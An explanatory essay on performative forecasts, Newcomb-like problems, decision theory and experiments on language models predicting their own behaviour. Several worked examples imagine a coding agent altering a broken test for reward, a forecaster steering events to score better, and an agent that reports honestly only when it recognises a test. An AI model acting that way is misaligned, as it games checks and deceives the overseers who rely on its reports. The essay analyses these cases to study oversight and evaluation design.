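For an announced probability, stability under a strictly proper score means being a fixed point. The optimal announcement is usually different. In the example with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, the expected Brier score is

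f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (f(p) − p)² = 0.9 − 2.4p + 2.2p²

which is lowest at about p = 0.545. A forecaster who wants the best score will announce 54.5%, and the actual rate will be 57.3%. The understatement costs a little accuracy, but it pushes the rate further from 50% and so makes outcomes easier to predict.

The distortion can be much larger when a forecast makes the predicted event more likely. Suppose the probability of a run on a bank is 0.35 + 0.5p after a newspaper announces p. The honest announcement is 70%, with an expected Brier score of 0.21. But the expected score is 0.35 − 0.2p, so the forecaster gets the best score by announcing 100%. The probability of a run then rises to 85%, and the expected score improves to 0.15. A scoring rule that rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence here causes both the forecast error and the extra risk to the bank.

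Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that changing the scoring rule can't fix this in general. For every strictly proper rule, there are response functions that have a single fixed point but give some other announcement a better score. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear responses, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

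With only two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes can build a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring announcement as close to honest as desired. Under such a rule, the penalty for a given error has to vary enormously with the true probability, so a model trained on it might learn to predict well near 67% and badly near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule achieves arbitrary accuracy for every way that outcomes could respond to forecasts within the limit.

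Changing the training is more promising. The trainer records the probabilities that followed one forecast, holds them fixed, and adjusts the next forecast to match them. The model then gains nothing by making the world more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues find that, under suitable conditions, several procedures of this kind reach fixed points or come close.

This still doesn't settle which fixed point the forecaster reaches. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, also about a bank run but with a different response function, announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. If the newspaper keeps announcing the latest probability, its forecast will drift down to 10% if it starts at 55%, but up to 90% if it starts at 65%. Both final forecasts are honest, but the 90% forecast probably ruins the bank. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises the same concern about an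 AI system that forecasts share prices, which might predict a fall that happens only because investors read the prediction and sell. A system that chooses among fixed points to improve its own score has a reason to influence events, even if all its forecasts are accurate.

### Predicting a choice while making it

An agent that predicts its own choice while still deciding is also the audience for that prediction. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that an agent in this position can't assign probabilities to its options at all, which Levi described as deliberation crowding out prediction.

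Their main argument starts from the idea that a probability is a betting rate. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance should pay up to $7 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains. Suppose a woman is choosing between a concert worth $30 to her and a film worth $28, and a bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she sees the film. If she buys the ticket for x dollars and sees the film, she gets 28 + 10 − x, compared with 30 if she skips the ticket and goes to the concert. She should therefore buy at any price below $8 and then see the film. Her betting rate for the film appears to be 80%, although she would have chosen the concert without the bet.

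The rate also changes with the size of the prize:

| Prize if she sees the film | Price below which she should buy | Apparent probability |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | No positive price | 0% |
| $10 | $8 | 80% |
| $100 | $98 | 98% |

She should pay anything up to the full prize for a ticket on the concert, since she can make sure of winning. With $10 prizes, her apparent probabilities are 100% for the concert and 80% for the film, which can't both be right. Small prizes don't solve the problem, because if she valued the two evenings equally, her apparent probability would be 100% for each with any prize. Her willingness to bet depends on what she can gain by making the bet come true, so the bets don't measure how likely she thinks each choice is.

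The argument is sound up to this point. But Levi and Spohn conclude that she has no such probabilities, which follows only if a probability exists only where bets can measure it. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek both argued that deliberation is compatible with self-prediction. Bets can change what they are meant to measure in other cases too. A doctor who stood to win a fortune if a patient recovered might treat that patient more carefully, but it wouldn't follow that she had no opinion about the patient's chances before the bet.

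Levi and Spohn also argued that probabilities for one's own options are useless, because an option's expected value depends on what would happen if one took it, not on how likely one is to take it. This is true for the choice itself, but the probabilities can still help with other decisions. The woman may need to decide now whether to book a taxi near the concert hall, which requires some idea of where she will be this evening.

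Levi also objected that if an agent is sure it will choose rationally, it must give its inferior options a probability of zero, and then they no longer seem to be options. James Joyce answers that an agent's beliefs about its choice can change as it deliberates, and that it need not base them only on past evidence, because its decision helps to make them true. If a woman has chosen concerts on nine of the last ten occasions but now decides to see a film, she may reasonably become certain that she will see it.

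Yang Liu and Huw Price think much of the dispute is about words. In their view, Levi and Spohn are right that a deliberating agent lacks probabilities for its own options if probabilities are betting rates, but the agent can have them on a broader definition. Liu and Price think the thesis still has a valid core, because someone who is deciding can settle what she will do by making up her mind, and nobody else can do that for her.

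Neither side's argument rules out a system predicting its choice in a situation that someone only describes to it. A language model asked what it would do about a broken test isn't yet deciding whether to alter one. It could answer from general knowledge, from records of its behaviour, or by self-simulation, in which it internally computes the answer it would give. The difficulty arises when making the prediction becomes part of the decision being predicted.

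### The 5-and-10 problem

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss such a case in their work on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. An agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own program and the rules of the situation, and it compares the options by searching for proofs of what each would lead to. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields more money than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

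This seems safe, but consider the following statement, called S:

*If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10, it gets $0.*

In the standard logic of proofs, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. So if the agent takes the $5, both halves of S are true. The second half is true only because the agent does not take the $10.

The agent can then reason about its own program:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S short enough for the search to find.
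2. The agent finds it and takes the $5, because S gives $5 the higher payoff.
3. Since the agent takes the $5, S is true.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true.

Step 4 alone doesn't show that S has a proof. But by Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. So if the search runs long enough, the agent finds a proof of S and takes the $5. Its logic is valid, but it mistakenly uses a conditional that is true only because of what it will choose as a guide to what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

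Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 can't calculate its expected payoff given that it does, because the calculation divides by a probability of zero. One remedy is to have the agent occasionally choose at random, so that every option has a positive probability. But an action taken at random may have different results from the same action taken on purpose.

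Another remedy, known as the chicken rule, has the agent immediately take any option it proves it won't take. Under the rules of the situation, taking the $10 brings $10, so if the agent proved S, it would also prove that it doesn't take the $10. The chicken rule would then make it take the $10, and S would be false. If the agent's proof system proves only true statements, it therefore can't prove S, and the agent takes the $10.

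## When a prediction turns a choice into evidence

A hidden prediction can matter to a chooser even when neither the prediction nor the choice affects the other. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle of this kind that came from the physicist William Newcomb. Philosophers still disagree about the answer.

### Newcomb's problem

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a reliable predictor forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The chooser knows all of this.

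| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, and nothing the chooser does now can change what is in the box. Yet most one-boxers leave with a million dollars and most two-boxers leave with a thousand. The choice is evidence of what the predictor expected, even though it doesn't cause the prediction, and this link is called an *evidential correlation*.

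Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes the link into account. It weights each outcome by the probability of the state S given the act A:

EDT value of A = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

where U is how much the chooser values the outcome and the states S are things the act can't influence, such as the contents of the box. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the plain probability of each state, which is the same whatever the chooser does:

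CDT value of A = Σ P(S) × U(A and S)

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, considers a predictor that is right 90% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. CDT requires a fixed probability that the box is full. *Can you control the past?* uses 1%, which makes one-boxing worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. At 99% the values would be $990,000 and $991,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at any other fixed probability too.

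The usual argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists accept this but reply that the problem rewards irrational choices. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, they can also agree that someone who expects to face the problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its forecast. But they hold that once the box has been filled or left empty, taking both boxes is the rational choice. A developer could instill the disposition to one-box in an AI agent, since training comes before any prediction about the trained agent.

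CDT also has an awkward case, which Gallow discusses in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*. Someone must drink one of two vials. A predictor who is right 60% of the time has poisoned the vial she expected the person to choose. For a tiny fee, the person can let a coin decide, and the predictor can't foresee how it will land. The chance of death is 60% without the coin and 50% with it, so the fee looks worth paying. But a person who hasn't made up their mind thinks each vial is 50% likely to hold the poison, and under CDT either vial is then a better choice than paying for the coin. James Joyce defends this verdict. He suggests that people who want to pay are confusing this decision with an earlier one about whether to use a coin at all, where CDT would favor paying. Gallow finds it hard to see why that difference should matter, since an unaided pick is just as likely to be fatal in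 both cases.

Cases with the structure of Newcomb's problem can arise without a mysterious predictor. If two people who think alike must each decide, in isolation, whether to cooperate with the other, each one's choice is evidence of what the other will do. Such cases are easy to build in software, because many copies of one program can run at once. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, expects them to become important in practice as AI systems make more decisions on their own.

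Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which such copies share. They tell the chooser to ask which output would have the best results. If an accurate predictor works by running the chooser's decision procedure, the same function produces both the prediction and the choice. The chooser then finds the million in the box if the function outputs "one-box" and finds the box empty if it outputs "two-box".

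This is persuasive for exact copies, but a predictor can be accurate in other ways. It might look up what the agent did last time, or go by which company made it. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* mentions the idea that exact copies are fully under an agent's "logical control", but the hard cases involve predictors that only roughly resemble the agent, where it isn't clear how much of the agent's function the predictor is running.

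### How accurate the predictor has to be

Let *a* be the probability that the predictor is right about a chooser who one-boxes, and *b* the probability that it is right about one who two-boxes. Let M be the large prize and k the small one. One-boxers get M whenever the predictor is right about them. Two-boxers always get k, and also get M whenever the predictor is wrong about them. So:

- EDT value of one-boxing = aM
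- EDT value of two-boxing = (1 − b)M + k

One-boxing has the higher value if aM > (1 − b)M + k, which rearranges to

a + b − 1 > k/M

The left side is the probability of finding the million given one-boxing minus the probability of finding it given two-boxing, so it measures how much the choice reveals about the contents of the box. The right side is the small prize divided by the large one.

With the usual prizes, k/M is 0.001. If the predictor is equally accurate with both kinds of chooser, 2a − 1 must exceed 0.001, so EDT recommends taking only one box at any accuracy above 50.05%. In Gallow's version, a predictor who is right 60% of the time has written the chooser a cheque. It is for £1,000,000 if she expected him to hand over £1,000, and for £1,000 if she didn't. The EDT value of handing over the money is £599,400, compared with £400,600 for keeping it.

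Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether the condition holds. Suppose 90% of agents one-box, and a predictor follows the most-common-answer baseline and predicts "one-box" every time. It is right 90% of the time, but a = 1 and b = 0, so a + b − 1 = 0. Every agent finds a million in the box whatever it chooses, so its choice is no evidence about what the box contains, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

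The table compares four predictors, again assuming that 90% of agents one-box.

| Predictor | a | b | Overall accuracy | a + b − 1 | EDT advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "one-box" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 90% | 0.00 | −$1,000 |
| Better with one-boxers | 0.95 | 0.45 | 90% | 0.40 | $399,000 |
| Equally good with both | 0.70 | 0.70 | 70% | 0.40 | $399,000 |
| Equally good with both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% | 0.80 | $799,000 |

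The predictor with 70% accuracy gives an agent a strong reason to one-box, while the lazy predictor with 90% accuracy gives it none. If an evaluator reports only that it predicts an agent's choices with 90% accuracy, readers can't calculate what the agent's choice is evidence of. The evaluator would have to report its accuracy separately for each choice, and measuring it for a rare choice may take many runs.

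Even *a* and *b* can mislead an agent if they are measured across a mixed population. Suppose half of all agents come from company X, which trains them to one-box, and half from company Y, which trains them to two-box. In each group, 95% do as they were trained. A predictor that uses only the company's name will be right about 95% of one-boxers and 95% of two-boxers, so a + b − 1 = 0.9. But it predicts "one-box" for every agent from X, including the 5% that two-box. An agent that knows it comes from X therefore already knows that its box is full, and its own choice tells it nothing more. The agent should use the values of *a* and *b* that hold given everything it already knows.

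### The tickle defence

Some defenders of EDT have argued that choosers always know enough about themselves for the correlation to disappear. Their argument began with medical cases. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a craving to smoke. EDT seems to imply that people shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. But a woman who notices the craving already has that evidence, and smoking gives her no more. The argument is called the "tickle defense", after the craving, or "tickle", that she notices.

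Ellery Eells extended the argument to Newcomb's problem. He argued that whatever the predictor detects must influence a rational chooser through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what these are, she can learn nothing more about the common cause from her choice. The probability of a full box is then the same whether she one-boxes or two-boxes, so a + b − 1 = 0 given what she knows, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

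The argument assumes that choosers know a lot about themselves. David Lewis and John Pollock objected that some choosers don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't act on them, and that a theory of rational choice should give these people good advice too. Paul Horwich added that even someone who knows her beliefs and desires may not know how they produce her choice. If the predictor understands that mechanism and she doesn't, she can still learn something about the prediction from her choice. Oesterheld also rejects Eells's claim that EDT and CDT always recommend the same act, based on arguments in Ahmed's book-length defence of EDT, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

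Brian Skyrms raised a different problem by modelling deliberation as a process that takes time. In his model, the chooser gradually becomes more confident that she will take whichever option currently looks better. As she becomes nearly certain which option she will take, she learns more about her own inclinations, so she can infer less about the box from her choice.

To see what goes wrong, suppose that a + b − 1 = 3.2x(1 − x), an invented formula in which x is her current probability of two-boxing. At x = 0.5 the correlation is 0.8, so one-boxing looks much better and x falls. As x approaches zero, so does the correlation, and at about x = 0.0003 it reaches 0.001, where the two options have equal value. If x fell further, two-boxing would look better and x would rise again. So she ends up 99.97% sure that she will one-box, but never quite decides. She settles on two-boxing only if she was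 almost certain of it from the start.

Huttegger thinks Skyrms's chooser stops reflecting too early. If the options have equal value but her choice would still be evidence about what is in the box, she has more to learn about herself. In his model she keeps learning until the correlation is gone. She may lean towards one-boxing for a while, but she ends up certain to take both boxes. This restores the tickle defence for choosers who can learn everything relevant about themselves by reflection. Huttegger accepts that the two theories can still disagree when a chooser expects not to be fully effective as an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they may also disagree if the predictor knows more about her decision-making than she does.

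For AI agents, that last exception may be the normal case, because a developer often has activations and records of past runs that the agent lacks. The agent's self-knowledge would have to be very good to make up for this. Suppose that half of all agents are disposed to one-box and half to two-box, that the predictor detects this disposition without error, and that agents act on it 90% of the time. If the agent has no self-knowledge, a + b − 1 is 0.8. Now suppose that the agent can also read its own disposition but sometimes misreads it, and that these errors are otherwise unrelated to its choice.

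| How often the agent reads its disposition correctly | a + b − 1, given what the agent knows |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than guessing) | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.67 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 99.99% | 0.0009 |

With the usual prizes, EDT recommends two-boxing only if the correlation is below 0.001. An agent that predicts itself correctly 99% of the time is still far from that point. Good self-prediction therefore weakens the evidence that a choice provides, but removes it only if the agent knows nearly everything the predictor used. Privileged access would make this easier, because the outsider's prediction would rest on less information.

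EDT can also fail when an agent predicts itself too well. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an ideal reasoner that knows its own source code should already know what it will do. It then can't calculate an EDT value for the option it won't choose, for the same reason as in the 5-and-10 problem.

Reuben Stern traces the dispute between evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) to a disagreement about the nature of choice. Gallow replies that knowing whether one is predictable matters only under EDT. If an agent facing Newcomb's problem believes it can choose in a way that no predictor could foresee, then under EDT it should take both boxes in that way, whereas under CDT it should take both boxes whether or not anyone can predict its choice.

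### Training against a predictor

People who train and test AI systems are predictors too, and an agent's rewards may depend on what they expect it to do. In reinforcement learning, an agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that bring high rewards. The standard theory assumes that the reward depends on the situation and the action. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study what happens when the reward also depends on the agent's *policy*, its probabilities of choosing each action.

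Their example is a self-driving car that could drive carefully or aggressively. A developer might let the car pick a style at random each day and compare the results. Careful days would probably look better, because they bring fewer accidents for a small loss of time. But if the cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn to cut in front of them, and trips take much longer than in the experiment. The experiment measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but not the effect of being known as a careful driver.

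The same thing can happen with the broken test. Suppose an evaluator estimates how often the current version of a coding agent reports faulty tests, and gives the agent extra computing time, worth 10, with a probability equal to that rate. Altering the test is worth another 5 in either case. If the agent reports with probability x, the average rewards are:

- for reporting: 10x
- for altering: 10x + 5
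- for the policy as a whole: x(10x) + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

These are the payoffs Bell and colleagues use for Newcomb's problem, with reporting in place of one-boxing. The best policy is to report every time, which earns 10. But an agent that learns by comparing the average rewards of the two actions will find that altering earns 5 more at every value of x. Training will therefore remove the honesty the evaluator meant to reward, as the agent alters tests more and more often until it does so every time and earns only 5.

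Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result for *value-based* agents, which estimate the reward for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If such an agent settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes is among the best available to an agent with that policy. In the example, always altering is ratifiable, but always reporting isn't, because an agent known to report would gain by altering.

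The proof assumes that the agent eventually picks the highest-rated action almost every time, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. Several common learning methods satisfy the second assumption if the agent keeps trying every action, its learning rate is suitable, and rewards change smoothly with its policy. The last condition is realistic when an evaluator tests the agent on a sample of cases, because even with a strict pass mark, the agent's chance of passing rises gradually with its true rate of reporting.

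The result is weaker if the agent stops exploring. An agent that has settled on always reporting may then never learn that altering would earn more reward, so it could keep the best policy by accident.

Some agents never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveller must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death goes to whichever city he expects the traveller to choose. Bell and colleagues let Death predict the traveller's probabilities but not the outcome of a random draw, so the best policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that nearly always takes the highest-rated action can't do this. It keeps choosing one city until its estimate for that city falls, then switches to the other, and keeps alternating indefinitely.

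Agents whose choice probabilities vary smoothly with their estimates can do better. In a version where meeting Death in Aleppo is less bad, the best policy is to go there two-thirds of the time. In simulations, these agents reliably found that policy as long as the researchers reduced the randomness in the agents' choices slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which these agents move away from the only ratifiable policy whenever they come near it.

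Everything so far depends on the predictor forecasting a policy. If it forecasts each action instead, the same kind of learner can end up one-boxing. Suppose the predictor is right about a share *a* of one-boxing choices and a share *b* of two-boxing choices. Then one-boxing earns aM on average and two-boxing earns (1 − b)M + k, which are the EDT values. An agent that learns from average rewards will one-box whenever a + b − 1 > k/M, without any theory of rational choice. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports an early experiment in which simple learning agents chose the action with the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem.

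Bell and colleagues think predicting the policy is more realistic for AI. A program can draw random numbers that an outsider can't foresee, but the outsider can still estimate its probabilities by reading the code or running the program many times. Real cases may be mixed, though, since most of what happens to a self-driving car depends on its actions, not its reputation. The theory covers only value-based learning, and much of it is limited to a single repeated decision. Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use on language models, for later work. One possible remedy is for the agent to learn the value of whole policies instead of single actions, but they say it isn't yet clear how practical this is.

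### When the overseer scores the choice

The reward can also depend on a view about evidence and causation. Oesterheld considers an *approval-directed* agent, which tries to get the highest possible score from an overseer. The overseer scores each act by how much it expects the act to have achieved its goal, such as making money. Both the agent and the overseer calculate expected values, and one might use EDT while the other uses CDT. Oesterheld asks which theory the agent's behaviour will follow.

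Whether the overseer's decision theory affects the agent's choice depends on what the overseer sees. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is 90% accurate, and the overseer counts the money afterwards and uses the amount earned as the score. The overseer doesn't need to infer anything from the agent's choice, so its own decision theory makes no difference. An agent that uses evidential decision theory expects a higher score from one-boxing, while one that uses causal decision theory expects a higher score from two-boxing.

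Now suppose the overseer never sees the money and scores only the act. An overseer that uses EDT gives one-boxing a score of 900,000 and two-boxing a score of 101,000. If it uses CDT and thinks the box had an even chance of being full, the scores are 500,000 and 501,000. The agent knows how the overseer calculates, and its act directly causes the score, so it will take the act with the higher score whether it uses EDT or CDT itself, and the overseer's theory determines which act that is.

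| What the overseer bases the score on | Whose decision theory the behaviour follows |
|---|---|
| The outcome | The agent's |
| The act alone | The overseer's |

After the agent one-boxes, an overseer who believes in CDT agrees that it probably has a million dollars, so the most accurate score is high. But if she scores accurately from the act alone, she trains the agent to one-box, which she considers irrational. To train it to two-box, she has to use a scoring formula that she knows gives inaccurate estimates of how much money the agent made.

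Oesterheld's result holds for a single decision by an agent that already understands its situation, so it doesn't describe how an agent learns. He assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows, and that all correlations come from ordinary causes. The second assumption excludes the purely logical link between two copies of a program, although he expects the result to carry over. He also considers only overseers that look at the act alone or the outcome alone. If an overseer looks at the act and part of the outcome, developers who want a particular kind of behaviour have to get both the agent's and the overseer's decision theories right. If they want the overseer's theory to determine the agent's behaviour, the overseer should score the act before it sees any results, which makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning.

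### Evaluators that simulate the agent

Evaluators can often predict an AI agent more directly by running a copy of it. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes training environments that run such a copy at every step. In one of them, the environment computes what the agent would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. The agent gets +1 if its real action is the same and −1 if it isn't, so it earns rewards by ignoring past rewards. An agent might notice this pattern and start ignoring rewards on purpose. But its simulated copy has seen only zeros and has no pattern to notice, so the two may act differently, in which case the agent gets −1 because it learned from its rewards. To do well, the agent has to predict what it would do if it had only ever received zeros.

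Simulation can also make cooperation possible between parties who wouldn't otherwise trust each other. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other before acting. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Part of the paper is about how hard it is to tell whether a game with the simulation option has an equilibrium that improves on every equilibrium of the original game.

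An invented game shows how such an improvement can happen. A developer can give a coding agent a job or decline. If the developer gives it the job, the agent finds a broken test. If the agent reports the test, the developer gains 10 and the agent gains 5. If it alters the test, the developer loses 40 and the agent gains 8. If the developer declines, both get nothing. Without simulation, the agent would alter the test, so the developer declines.

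Now suppose the developer can pay 1 to simulate the agent, see exactly what it would do, and give it the job only if it would report. If the agent alters tests with probability q, simulating saves the developer 40q on average, which equals the cost of 1 when q = 2.5%. If the developer simulates with probability p, the agent gets 5 on average for reporting and 8(1 − p) for altering, and these are equal when p = 37.5%. At these rates, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The developer earns 8.75 on average and the agent earns 5, so both do better than before.

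The agent in this game is more reliable when simulation costs less. If the cost falls from 1 to 0.2, the agent alters tests only 0.5% of the time. The developer still simulates 37.5% of the time, because that rate depends only on what the agent stands to gain. But simulation doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the game has another equilibrium in which the agent would always alter the test and the developer declines without simulating. The developer can't do better against such an agent, and the agent gains nothing by changing because it never gets the job.

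The calculation assumes that the simulation shows what the agent will do on this particular job, including any random draw. If the agent draws again on the real job, the developer learns only how a similar run turned out. The simulation must also look real to the agent, because an agent that recognises a test can report in the test and alter on the real job.

An agent that can't tell whether it is being simulated has a reason to behave well that even CDT accepts. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor works by simulating the chooser, and the chooser thinks there is a probability s that it is the simulated copy. If it is, one-boxing causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the real box. If it isn't, one-boxing loses $1,000. An agent that cares how much money the real chooser gets should therefore one-box if

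sM > (1 − s)k

With the usual prizes, this holds whenever s is above about 0.1%. The agent's choice is then more than evidence of the prediction, because for all the agent knows, that choice determines the prediction.

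## Experiments that train a model to predict itself

Whether an agent's choice is evidence of anything depends partly on how well the agent can already predict itself. In 2024 Binder and colleagues set out to measure this ability in language models by training OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B ("Llama 70B") to answer questions about their own behaviour. Several later experiments adapt or criticise this design. The version Binder and colleagues published at a conference in 2025 has the same main figures and adds more detailed results.

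### One question, step by step

In one of their examples, the researchers ask the model to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount", and it writes "Fuji". In a separate conversation, where the model has no record of this answer, they quote the same request and ask what the second character of its response would be. The correct prediction is "u", because the model actually wrote "Fuji".

The correct answer depends on which mountain the model would have named, and the phrase alone doesn't determine that. If the model would have written "Everest", it should predict the second letter, "v"; if "Kilimanjaro", it should predict "i". Knowing about mountains narrows the possibilities but doesn't show which one this model would name.

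The model has to reply with the character immediately, without writing out its reasoning. If it could write out its reasoning, it would write "Fuji" and read off the second letter, which is hardly more difficult than answering the original request. Instead, it has to do both steps within the computation that produces a single token.

### Training the target and the outsider

The researchers trained each model on about 30,000 such questions, using the model's own behaviour as the correct answers. They drew the training questions from six kinds of task and kept six other kinds only for testing.

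| Kind of prompt | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a text | Wikipedia sentences | Sentences from stories |
| Continue a list | Countries, colours | Animals, English words |
| Choose in a dilemma | Gaining wealth, gaining power | Short-term reward, self-preservation |
| Answer an exam question | ARC (school science) | MMLU (many subjects) |

The models were tested on new tasks, but they predicted the same properties of their answers as in training. For example, a model trained to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions was tested on predicting the second character of the animal names it would give. Success therefore shows that models can apply the skill to new subject matter, but not that they can answer new kinds of questions about themselves.

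On the test tasks, average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 70B, and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5. Scores near 50% are better than they look because many of the questions have dozens of possible answers. The trained GPT-4o correctly predicted the second character of its answer about half the time, up from 19% before training. It scored 87% when predicting which side it would take in a dilemma, but that question has only two possible answers, so guessing would also score higher.

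The researchers then trained other models on the same examples of each target's behaviour. GPT-4o is the more capable model, but it predicted Llama 70B's behaviour with only 31.8% accuracy, compared with 48.5% for Llama 70B itself. Llama 70B predicted GPT-4o's behaviour with 36.6% accuracy, compared with 49.4% for GPT-4o itself. Greater general ability can't explain these results, because each model predicted itself more accurately than the other model did. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

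Training on more examples didn't close the gap. GPT-4o predicted Llama 70B with 30.8% accuracy after 1,000 examples, 35.2% after 10,000 and 35.1% after 30,000. Rewording the questions didn't close it either. The questions addressed the predicting model as "you" even though they were about another model, so Binder and colleagues replaced "you" with "another model" when GPT-4o was predicting GPT-4. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy.

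The targets also learned something about their less likely answers. The training examples contained only each model's most probable answer, so they gave no direct information about how often it would give any other. Yet when Llama 70B predicted the second character of an animal's name, the average gap between its predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 points before training to 8.7 after it. GPT-4o's gap when predicting Llama 70B was 21.3 points. On the dilemmas, however, Llama 70B's gap when predicting itself was 25.3 points, compared with 19.5 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's gap when predicting itself was smaller than the outside predictor's on all four properties compared.

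### Changing the behaviour after training

A trained model might only have memorised facts about how it used to behave. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about hypothetical behaviour. This also changed GPT-4o's behaviour on prompts outside the 1,000, and the researchers tested its predictions on prompts where its behaviour had changed. If the model had only memorised old facts about itself, its predictions should have matched its old behaviour.

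GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. For GPT-4, the figures were 33.6% and 12.2%. On the dilemmas, where a changed answer can only be the opposite one, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 76% of the time.

Llama 70B's results were less clear. Its predictions also matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour on average, by 30.4% to 19.5%. But when asked whether its answer would be one of two listed options, it predicted its old behaviour 70% of the time. Models also began to lose the ability to predict themselves when the researchers used more than 1,000 of Claude's answers.

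Binder and colleagues call this indirect evidence of introspection. It counts as evidence only if another model, given the same 1,000 answers, couldn't have predicted how GPT-4o's behaviour would shift on unrelated prompts. That seems likely, since such side effects often surprise even the people who train models.

### Where self-prediction failed

Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as the most-common-answer baseline, and only GPT-4o scored slightly above it. This is partly because the researchers counted refusals as errors. But the predictions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also matched their own behaviour no better than they matched that of other models. The experiment therefore shows what developers can train a model to do, but gives little reason to trust a model's predictions about itself without that training.

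Training didn't help with long outputs. Models failed to beat the baseline at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the length of their answer. Accuracy fell quickly even within short answers. The trained GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its answer 62% of the time, the second word 15% and the third 9%. A coding agent facing a broken test may produce many pages of output as it reads files and runs code before deciding what to do, so its choice is much harder to predict than the sentiment of a film review.

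A model trained to predict its own behaviour could also do no better than an outsider. Chatbots sometimes abandon a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?", and the 2024 preprint reports an experiment on whether models can predict when they will switch. After training on this question, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, against a 50% baseline. GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, predicted Llama 70B's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy. This counts heavily against relying on self-prediction, because developers have far more reason to care about yielding to pressure than about second characters.

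The training also failed to improve self-knowledge more generally. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, the trained GPT-4o scored 0.48, while a GPT-4o that had practised similar tasks without predicting itself scored 0.49. The trained model's score did rise from 0.26 to 0.41 on one part of the benchmark, but that part tests how well models predict their own tokens, which is close to what it had practised. The model got no better at predicting whether its answers would be correct or at coordinating with copies of itself.

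### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models predict themselves by self-simulation. A language model is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. In the example above, earlier layers would compute "Fuji", just as they would if someone had asked for the completion, and later layers would convert "Fuji" into "u".

This would explain why the models fail at long outputs. A model normally produces one token per pass through its layers, so in one pass it may be able to compute the first word of its answer, but not a whole film review. It would also explain how models trained only on their most probable answers could predict the probabilities of other answers, because computing the next word means computing a probability for every candidate. If the same computation produces both the answer and the prediction, fine-tuning that changes one should tend to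 change the other, as it did for GPT-4o.

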